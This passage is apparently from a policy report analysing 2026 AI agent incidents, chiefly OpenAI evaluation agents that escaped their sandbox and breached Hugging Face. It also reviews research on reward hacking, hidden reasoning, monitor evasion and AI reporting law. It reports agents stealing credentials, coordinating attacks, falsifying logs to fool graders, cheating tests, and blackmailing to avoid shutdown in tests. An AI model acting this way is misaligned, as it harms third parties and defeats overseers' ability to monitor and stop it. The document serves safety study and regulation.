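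Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents took the service down. After another alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and signs that somebody had taken over the whole service. They shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had rebuilt it, fixed the known weaknesses and reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet a team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it again eight days earlier.

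OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Within about a day, agents found another way onto the internet, and later on 8 July they had a new message board.

### The breach and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's own security was the only barrier left. It did not keep the agents out, but the company detected them and announced an intrusion on 16 July.

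The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It did not know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about a different attack, in which agents had targeted OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. On 20 July responders investigating that attack found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies worked out that they were looking at the same events. OpenAI stopped the evaluations, told Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

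OpenAI says the attack on its own systems played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed the breach eight days after it ended, but about eight weeks after an internal team first saw agents on the internet without permission.

### Were the warnings recognisable at the time?

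OpenAI concedes that it might have acted sooner on some of the early signals. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than that concession. OpenAI responded on 5 July, before the breach, but its fixes kept the agents off the internet for only about two days, so an earlier response would not necessarily have prevented the breach.

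Some of the early events would have been easier for staff to recognise as precursors than others. The note of 12 May would have been hard to interpret, because a request for a missing file looks harmless and few people would have guessed that hundreds of agents would later organise an attack through similar notes.

The internet access of 26 May was much easier to recognise as a warning. OpenAI had cut these agents off from the internet because of what they might do there, so the path from the sandbox to the outside world was already known, and staff could see that a barrier on it had failed without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. By 27 June responders could see agents communicating, moving through the network and using a shared service in ways nobody had authorised, during a test of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The event caused trivial harm, but it was serious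 because little remained to stop the agents except the staff's power to end the run and the defences of whichever company the agents might reach.

The on-call staff's reaction is partly understandable. ExploitGym asks models to hack, so evidence of hacking may have looked like the test working as intended. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, is also common in training, and most cases are simple shortcuts such as finding answers on public websites. Someone who sees many harmless cheats tends to treat the next one as harmless too, much as shuttle engineers came to accept damaged O-rings.

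The information was also scattered, as it had been at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island. One team knew about the internet access in May, the responders of 27 June knew about the message board, and the leaders who treated the July outage as a security problem apparently did not know how significant either was. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is still reviewing how this happened, and that its present system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim about monitoring is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying exactly what to look for, and an alert on 27 June had not been enough.

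### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. The three took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

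Their work covers the attack in much more detail than the warnings. OpenAI set the period under investigation at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the events of May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and whether the case belonged to a broader pattern. As a result, almost everything known about who noticed what in May and June comes from OpenAI alone.

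The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their text notes it. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

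Critics quoted in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) thought the arrangement was too weak. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups such as METR depend on the companies for continued access. Neither objection shows that Wijk and colleagues got anything wrong. But even an honest investigation cannot establish how good the warnings were if it covers only the week of a breach.

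### Other cases, and how long they stayed private

Behaviour like that seen in July was already on record. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. For the assessment, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents had taken steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* rates each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Twenty-five of the 44 involved both.

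The collection shows that such behaviour was not limited to one test at OpenAI. Like other collections of incidents, it cannot show how often the behaviour occurs, and it probably overrepresents clumsy attempts at deception because successful ones stay hidden.

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, further cases came out over about two months.

| Case (all dates 2026) | Happened | Became public | Approximate delay | First made public by |
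|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three intrusions | April onwards | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Meta, one intrusion | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear | The press |
| OpenAI, German wiki | From May | Early September | 4 months | Outside researchers and the press |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | May | September | 4 months | Outside researchers |
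| Google, three intrusions | May | 18 September | 4 months | The press |
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics portal | June | 24 September | 3 months | The Australian government |
| Anthropic, a fourth intrusion | January | September | 8 months | Anthropic |

In five of the eight rows, someone outside the company made the event public. Each delay consists of the time the developer took to notice the event and the time it then took to tell the public. The longer part differed between companies.

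Anthropic was slow to notice that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, but it published its findings quickly. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It began on 23 July, had identified the three intrusions by the next day and published six days later. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, so victims of such intrusions can't be relied on to report them. The first search missed a set of transcripts, which is why Anthropic found the January intrusion only in August, while it was gathering material for METR.

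Google knew about its cases for about two months before the public did. Willison quotes press reports that its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May and that Google learned of this in July but confirmed it only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said the hacks did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped as soon as it determined that the companies were real. In effect, Google applied its own severity threshold. Judged by the barriers that failed, all three hacks were containment failures, and harm was prevented by the model's decision to stop, which Google had no way to guarantee.

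OpenAI's other cases are the most relevant to the July breach. Nolan reports that its agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits and sharing tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI replied that the episode resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. Nolan notes that no US law required OpenAI to disclose it. Willison lists an undisclosed attack in May on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent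 accessed non-public files as well as public ones.

In a brief disclosure, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another organisation's service during a test. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that Irregular, an outside firm running the test, had accidentally left the model with internet access.

### How one well-documented case can mislead

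The Hugging Face breach has the most detailed public timeline of any AI incident, so it is likely to shape what regulators look for, though there are several reasons for caution.

These events were less directly connected than a dated list makes them look. The rebuild of 6 July closed the route by which agents had taken over the package service in June, and the agents that reached Hugging Face used a different flaw. The connection was mostly in behaviour, since the main model had trained during the weeks when the first message board existed. Even if OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June, the breach might still have happened unless it had also changed the model or kept the evaluations closed until it had much stronger barriers. The June events were still good evidence of danger.

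The detailed account was also incomplete. In August OpenAI attributed the breach partly to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". By the end of September the public knew that OpenAI's agents had also used the wiki, attacked RubyGems and entered the Medicare portal, all before the breach. These cases make the July breach look less like an isolated accident. The technical report describes agents using other people's credentials on Hugging Face's site in May, but it mentions none of these three cases.

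In the Hugging Face breach, hundreds of agents cooperated and exploited unknown flaws to get out, whereas in each of Anthropic's four incidents a single model worked alone and the internet connection was open by mistake. A regulator who learned only from OpenAI's cases would watch for messages between agents and might miss a case like Anthropic's. The cases from different companies are also not all independent evidence about their models. Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using tests run by Irregular, as was OpenAI in another incident it disclosed in August, so part of the apparent wave of incidents reflects one contractor's set-up.

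First explanations can be wrong too. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation. Anyone classifying the incidents by cause at that point would have attributed them to faulty test equipment. In September Anthropic withdrew its July claim. Researchers had rerun the most serious case, in which a model uploaded malicious software to a public library, with the record edited to make it clearer that the target was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

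The hardest gap to fill is the number of similar warnings that did not lead to a breach. Every early event in OpenAI's timeline is there because a breach followed. Anthropic's second search gives some idea of how large the missing number could be. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had a model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents, made up of seven runs, and no others as serious, or roughly one serious run for every 1.3 million flags. A web address in a transcript is a far weaker sign than an agent with administrator rights over a shared service, so this ratio can't be used to estimate how often events like those of 27 June end in a breach. That estimate would require a count of the runs in which agents defeated a barrier and then stopped, failed or ran out of time.

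## Whether minor and catastrophic AI failures share causes

Suppose a regulator had that count, and knew how often agents get past a barrier and go no further. Treating the count as a warning of catastrophe would still take an argument, and for AI the argument has four premises:

1. *Shared pressures*: the training that produces small failures would also produce catastrophic ones.
2. *Shared barriers*: the same safeguards stand in the way of both.
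3. *Visibility*: somebody can see the small failures.
4. *Continuity*: the next models will resemble the present ones.

The common cause hypothesis, as researchers tested it on railways and in mines, concerns only whether minor and serious accidents arise from the same pressures. Plant managers can usually also assume that next year's pipes will be much like this year's, and that many faults will be visible because pipes don't actively conceal leaks. AI developers can't rely on future systems resembling current ones or on faults being visible.

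An engineer can use the argument to decide what to repair after a small failure as long as minor and catastrophic failures share either pressures or barriers. Using it to put a number on next year's risk requires all four premises to hold.

### What a model learns from a rewarded cheat

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If cheating scores well, the model learns to cheat more. If the same training also strengthens worse behavior, minor and catastrophic failures could share a cause.

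In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with loopholes. The models learned to cheat and also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told it about the loopholes, one of which was to end the program before any test ran. They then put the model in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could enlarge its role by framing a human colleague for breaking securities law. In another, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. The models that had learned to cheat misbehaved clearly more than before, while those that never learned to cheat did not.

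When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable in this case, a method called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach a model the same idea before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model endorsed the idea when asked, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36.

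All three groups committed the same minor offence but behaved very differently elsewhere. A report that a model cheated on its tests is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how its training presented the cheating. Even with that knowledge, the interpretation is uncertain, because Golechha and colleagues ran a similar replication and found no benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. The serious misbehaviour in all these experiments also took place in fictional scenarios.

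Other narrow habits besides cheating can spread in this way. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned (given further training on a small set of examples) to write insecure code without disclosing that it was insecure would also praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, which they called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether diluting the bad examples with good ones removes the problem. After training on a mixture that was 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when instructed to format its answers as Python code. Another model had learned from recipes that contained poison only if they contained fish. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user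 was bored on a fishing trip.

The recipe model supports the premise that minor and catastrophic failures share pressures, since a narrow fault in its training produced misbehaviour well beyond cooking. But that misbehaviour could be hard to detect, because a tester who didn't know about the fish would have passed the model.

### The training behind the Hugging Face breach

Laboratory experiments show that rewarding cheating can lead to worse behavior. OpenAI's review of its training records suggests that something similar happened before July 2026. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, but the site had no control for setting one. The agent discovered that its browser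 had unlimited privileges on the machine, used them to give itself the same privileges, changed the time and was also rewarded.

This sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model in the breach. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A regulator who saw only the overall rate would have missed that increase.

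Impossible tasks connect the early events with the attack more directly. The agents of 8 and 12 May looked for a way round their restrictions because they needed files they could not reach. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test from which the July attack came. Those tasks are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The harmless note in May and the attack in July thus both seem to have come from rewarding agents for finishing a task that had no legitimate solution. The trains that passed red signals are a similar case, since the same lapse was harmless or deadly depending on what lay beyond the signal.

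However, OpenAI's evidence is retrospective. Its researchers knew what they were looking for, and they had no comparison model trained without those rewards. The records make a common cause likely, but they don't show that removing the rewards would have prevented the breach.

### Evidence that training often stays where it was put

Some serious misbehaviour seems to have a different origin. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that training had mostly not rewarded such conduct by accident, either directly or through tasks meant to build other skills. Alignment improved during reinforcement learning, whereas accidental rewards would have made it worse. Their preferred explanation is that almost all of Claude's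 safety training had consisted of conversations, so when the model had to act on its own it fell back on what it had absorbed from stories about AI. If they are right, eliminating every reward hack would not necessarily have prevented the blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that good behaviour does not easily generalise to new situations. They trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the test. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its values. But training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the test and also reduced misbehaviour in the audits.

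Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training and did not appear in more realistic tests.

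These results conflict with the experiments on cheating less than they seem to. Most of them concern lessons that developers tried to teach through documents or model answers, whereas Jose and Stastny rewarded a model for actions it took itself. It is reasonable to assume that small and large failures come from the same pressures when training has rewarded the small failure and the same habit, taken further, would produce the large one, as when a model gets round a restriction to finish a task. A chatbot's error about a refund policy doesn't meet those conditions, and nobody has shown that such errors share causes with loss of control.

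### How one cheat becomes a thousand

A small failure can also become a large one if enough agents copy it, even if the failure itself stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating. Its instructions forbade the cheat, and it could report the fault instead. In one set of experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. The rate was 94% among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, and 4% among agents whose shared record held only honest work.

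Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though the cheats they saw were nearly always marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

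Agents did not keep cheating for long. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated on a new problem 39% of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if not. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Behavior also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they measure how cheating spreads better than how often it starts.

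This kind of copying is an example of the amplifying mechanism that Sornette proposes for the very largest accidents. Studying one agent's cheat in isolation would show why that agent cheated, but not why hundreds might follow. It is uncertain whether copying was decisive in July. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents would probably not have found the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Vaid's agents could all already see the record, so that doubt does not apply to them, but a programming exercise is very different from an attack on a company.

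### Which barriers a small failure tests

To escape human control permanently, an AI system would have to get out of its sandbox, avoid or outlast the monitoring, and keep running when people tried to shut it down. The July breach tested the sandbox and the monitoring but hardly tested shutdown. OpenAI reports that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the main model's family and locked away the files that contain the models. Staff later found one copy they had missed and shut it down on 29 July. The shutdown worked, but the agents had been trying to pass a test, so it is weak evidence about whether people could stop a system that resisted being shut down.

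Small AI failures test some of the barriers that would have to fail in a catastrophe and leave others untested. They can still be good precursors. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse never tested the containment building, for example. But nuclear analysts had failure rates for the barriers that remained, and nobody has failure rates for shutting down an AI system that resists.

The remaining barriers may also fail together. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, argues that methods for monitoring and controlling AI will probably stop working once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. It describes this breakdown as "highly correlated across different methods", because a model's growing ability would undermine them all. Adding more safeguards then achieves little, as with the reactor barriers. The way an agent defeats a barrier therefore matters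 too, because an agent that finds an unknown flaw in well-made software could probably defeat other barriers of the same sort, while one that uses a connection somebody left open has revealed only one mistake.

### The concealment objection

The most serious doubt about using small AI failures as warnings is that they may become hidden while the danger grows. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read the reasoning that agents wrote while working on a task and caught them cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the agents heavily on it, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

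A plant that rewards low injury figures can get the same result, recording fewer hand injuries while the same machine keeps causing them. The AI case is worse in one respect, because the plant's manager can inspect the machine, while a developer's best evidence of why a model did something is often its written reasoning, which the training had made less reliable here.

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that models can learn concealment even when the penalty applies only to their final actions. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so some of the evidence that written reasoning provides is being lost even without a penalty.

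The objection continues that training discourages the failures people notice, and so favours both models that behave well and models that misbehave unnoticed. A more capable model is more likely to go unnoticed. If it also had a lasting aim that its developers would oppose, its best strategy would be to behave perfectly until it could achieve that aim. Its first visible failure would then be the catastrophe, with no minor incidents before it.

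One reply is that hiding is a skill, and early attempts at it tend to be clumsy. The agents in the July breach tried to erase or falsify their records to fool the program that graded them, and according to OpenAI they were "highly explicit" about this in their reasoning. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on, but Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, says that some of the transcripts the investigators received contained disguised commands. People still discovered the attempts. If early attempts are usually clumsy, there should be a period in which models try to hide things and fail, but we can't infer from this how long that period will last.

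Developers can also look for evidence that does not depend on what a model writes. The alert of 27 June came from a tool that detected agents probing the network for open connections, and it would have been triggered whatever the agents wrote in their reasoning. Such evidence is reliable as long as the agents cannot alter the logs. Lindsey's team is working on a different source, the model's internal activity, which may reveal intentions that the model never writes down. This would be a strong answer to the objection if it worked reliably, but it is too early to say whether it will.

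Finally, a strategy of waiting requires an aim that lasts from one run to the next. The agents in July were mostly trying to pass the test in front of them, which gave them little reason to hold back. This may be less true of later models.

On balance, small failures are still useful warnings even if models conceal some of them. An agent breaking out of a sandbox is evidence of danger, however many other breakouts went unseen. But concealment makes a year with few reported failures less reassuring, because a drop in reports may mean that models behave better or that they hide more. Similarly, a low injury rate at a refinery gave no indication of the risk of an explosion.

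### What growing capability does to a measured rate

If serious failures per million runs double every six months, the average rate over the next year will be four times the average over the past year. A forecast for the next *T* months based on the past *T* months is too low by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of three months, a forecast based on a year of data is too low by a factor of 16. Collecting data for longer, the usual remedy when data are scarce, makes this error worse. Rates can also fall, as Claude's rate of blackmail in tests did after Anthropic changed its training, and a forecast based on old data is then too high.

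Growing capability also changes the ratio of small failures to large ones. Suppose there are a million attempts to get past three independent barriers that are equally hard to defeat.

| Chance of defeating each barrier | First barrier fails | All three fail | First-barrier failures per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 8 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

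When models become twice as good at defeating barriers, the number of small failures doubles and the number of catastrophes rises eightfold. A regulator who expected one catastrophe per 10,000 failures of the first barrier, based on past experience, would be wrong by a factor of four after the first change and by a factor of 100 after the second. The figures are invented, but the effect follows from multiplying probabilities, and it gets stronger with more barriers. Heinrich's triangle assumed a fixed ratio, which would be surprising for AI.

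### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Researchers have had some success with the narrower problem of predicting how often a given model will do something rare. A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a prompt that looks safe in one test may produce a harmful answer once in thousands of tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, but after 10,000 tries at each, it had complied at least once with 74%.

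Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to look ahead. They estimate, for each test prompt, the chance that the model gives the harmful answer. Then they take the ten riskiest prompts and extrapolate. If *Q*(*n*) is the chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest of *n* prompts, their method assumes that

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

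where *C* and *k* are constants fitted to the test results. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer one time in 1,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 prompts does so one time in 100. Then −ln *Q* has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third, and it should fall by another third with each further tenfold increase. The formula predicts about 1 in 22 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 8 for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who had never seen a harmful answer in testing could see one coming.

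Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Using 900 prompts, they forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000 prompts to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. They also forecast how often models would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere, but only in multiple-choice questions. Those answers may not reflect what a model would do if it had the chance. In most of the misuse tests, they measured the probability of one harmful sentence as a convenient stand-in for all the ways a model might give the same information.

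They assumed that the prompts in testing and in use come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how much forecasts depend on a related assumption, that a small test contains every important kind of prompt. Using real chatbot prompts labelled as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. If only one prompt in a million is of a kind that triggers the failure, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly contain none of them, and the fitted line will describe only the harmless majority. They propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this training cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60.

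Other methods also depend on the choice of prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of some rare faults, such as endless repetition, from as few as 200 queries. Their estimates vary substantially with the model and the way they generate prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in actual use.

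All of these forecasts concern a single model, but continuity is about the next one. The best evidence on that comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real conversations with an existing model, had its successor write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour to forecast how common it would be after release. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and any sensible forecast would get the order roughly right.

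The assumption that nothing will change is a more demanding baseline, and for GPT-5.4 the simulation beat it in only 11 of 20 categories, partly because nine of the rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5 from the previous model. Over one release, then, the next model often resembles the present one, but the exceptions can be large. The actual rate of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1, was 35.2 per 100,000 conversations, 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to an unrealistic simulation of the model's tools, which they think they can improve.

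This kind of forecasting is useful for behaviour that developers already know about and can count in ordinary conversations. It does not cover events like the July breach, because each method scores one prompt or reply at a time, and the breach grew out of messages among hundreds of agents over several days. It also predicts how often a model misbehaves, not how much damage follows.

### Which catastrophes have a minor version

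The four premises hold to different degrees for different threats. For loss of control, minor versions clearly exist. An agent that escapes its sandbox to look up an answer has taken the first steps that a far more dangerous system would take, and the same pressure may well drive both. The weak premises for this threat are visibility and continuity.

Cyberattacks by people who misuse AI also have minor versions, and these get past more of the barriers that a catastrophic attack would face. A criminal who uses a model to rob one small firm has got past the model's refusals, the developer's account monitoring and the victim's defences. Much the same barriers protect a hospital network or a power grid. OpenAI expects attackers to copy the kind of agent collective that attacked Hugging Face. Small attacks can show which methods work, but losses are so heavy-tailed that these attacks are a poor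 guide to how bad the worst one will be.

Biological attack is the hardest case because there is no steady run of small man-made epidemics to learn from. The closest minor event is a model giving somebody dangerous instructions, which Jones and colleagues tried to forecast. A developer can detect this and count it as a precursor, since one barrier has failed, but it can't observe the later barriers, such as getting hold of materials and making them work in a laboratory. It therefore can't tell whether a thousand such answers all went to curious students or whether one went to someone with a laboratory. Waiting for minor harm would be a particularly poor policy here, because there may not be any before a catastrophe.

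Minor incidents are most common among everyday harms, such as false statements, unfair decisions and bad medical advice. Within one kind of everyday harm, the common cause hypothesis is quite plausible, because the same wrong answer about a drug dose may be harmless to one user and fatal to another. If such harms become catastrophic, it will probably be because they accumulate across millions of users, and they are worth recording for that reason. But they are poor predictors of escape or attack, just as mining injuries from handling materials are poor predictors of deaths from haulage vehicles.

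### Whether there will be another warning

Cotra, speaking personally and not for the investigators, judges the July breach to be more than halfway from the reward hacks typical six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Those hacks involved a single agent that edited a test or read an answer file, while in July more than a thousand agents worked together for days and tried to cover their tracks. Cotra thinks that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, which could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. In Cotra's view, the breach may be the last clear warning before it is too late, because later agents could hide better and companies might play down what they found.

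The argument combines a failure of visibility with a failure of continuity, and both are credible. The claim of "more than half the way" is harder to assess. It describes how far the agents had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not a probability. It also extrapolates from two points, a typical hack and an extraordinary one.

OpenAI reads the same events differently, calling the breach misbehaviour in "an outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents to coincide. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This is evidence that the danger depends on the setting. But OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and its report makes the coincidence look less rare. More than a fifth of the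 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and similar tasks had turned up in training in May. OpenAI also describes persistence over long periods as crucial for complex work, so developers will keep encouraging it.

The next year or two may not settle the disagreement. If no comparable breach comes to light, OpenAI's reading will look right, because outliers seldom recur, but that outcome would also be consistent with Cotra's reading, which predicts that the next breach will be hidden.

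## AI laws that define reportable incidents by severity of harm

Regulators can use evidence about AI incidents only if developers share it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report certain events, nearly all of which involve serious harm that has already happened.

### California's critical safety incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

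- *Weight theft*: somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- *Catastrophe*: a "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm.
- *Loss of control*: a developer loses control of a model, and somebody is hurt or killed as a result.
- *Deception*: a model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

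A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three ways a model can contribute: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

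Under these thresholds, a developer might not have to report an escaped model that wrecked several data centres, doing $900 million of damage but hurting nobody. The damage is too small for the catastrophe category, and the loss-of-control category requires an injury, so the developer would have to report the escape only if the model had also deceived it. If a technician had broken a wrist because of the same escape, the developer would have had to report it.

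Deception is the only category that requires no harm. It sensibly excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", because researchers often provoke models into lying to study how they do it, and lying that an experiment was meant to produce is not an accident.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. This rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Read literally, it requires developers to warn someone about a model they have lost control of, and that is likely to injure someone tomorrow, only if the model has already hurt someone or been deceptive.

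A report only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The Attorney General can sue a developer for up to $1 million for each failure to report, but only if the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million the year before. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no penalty if they don't. Developers above the revenue threshold must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office might learn of a dangerous tendency from these summaries, but they don't have to mention any particular event.

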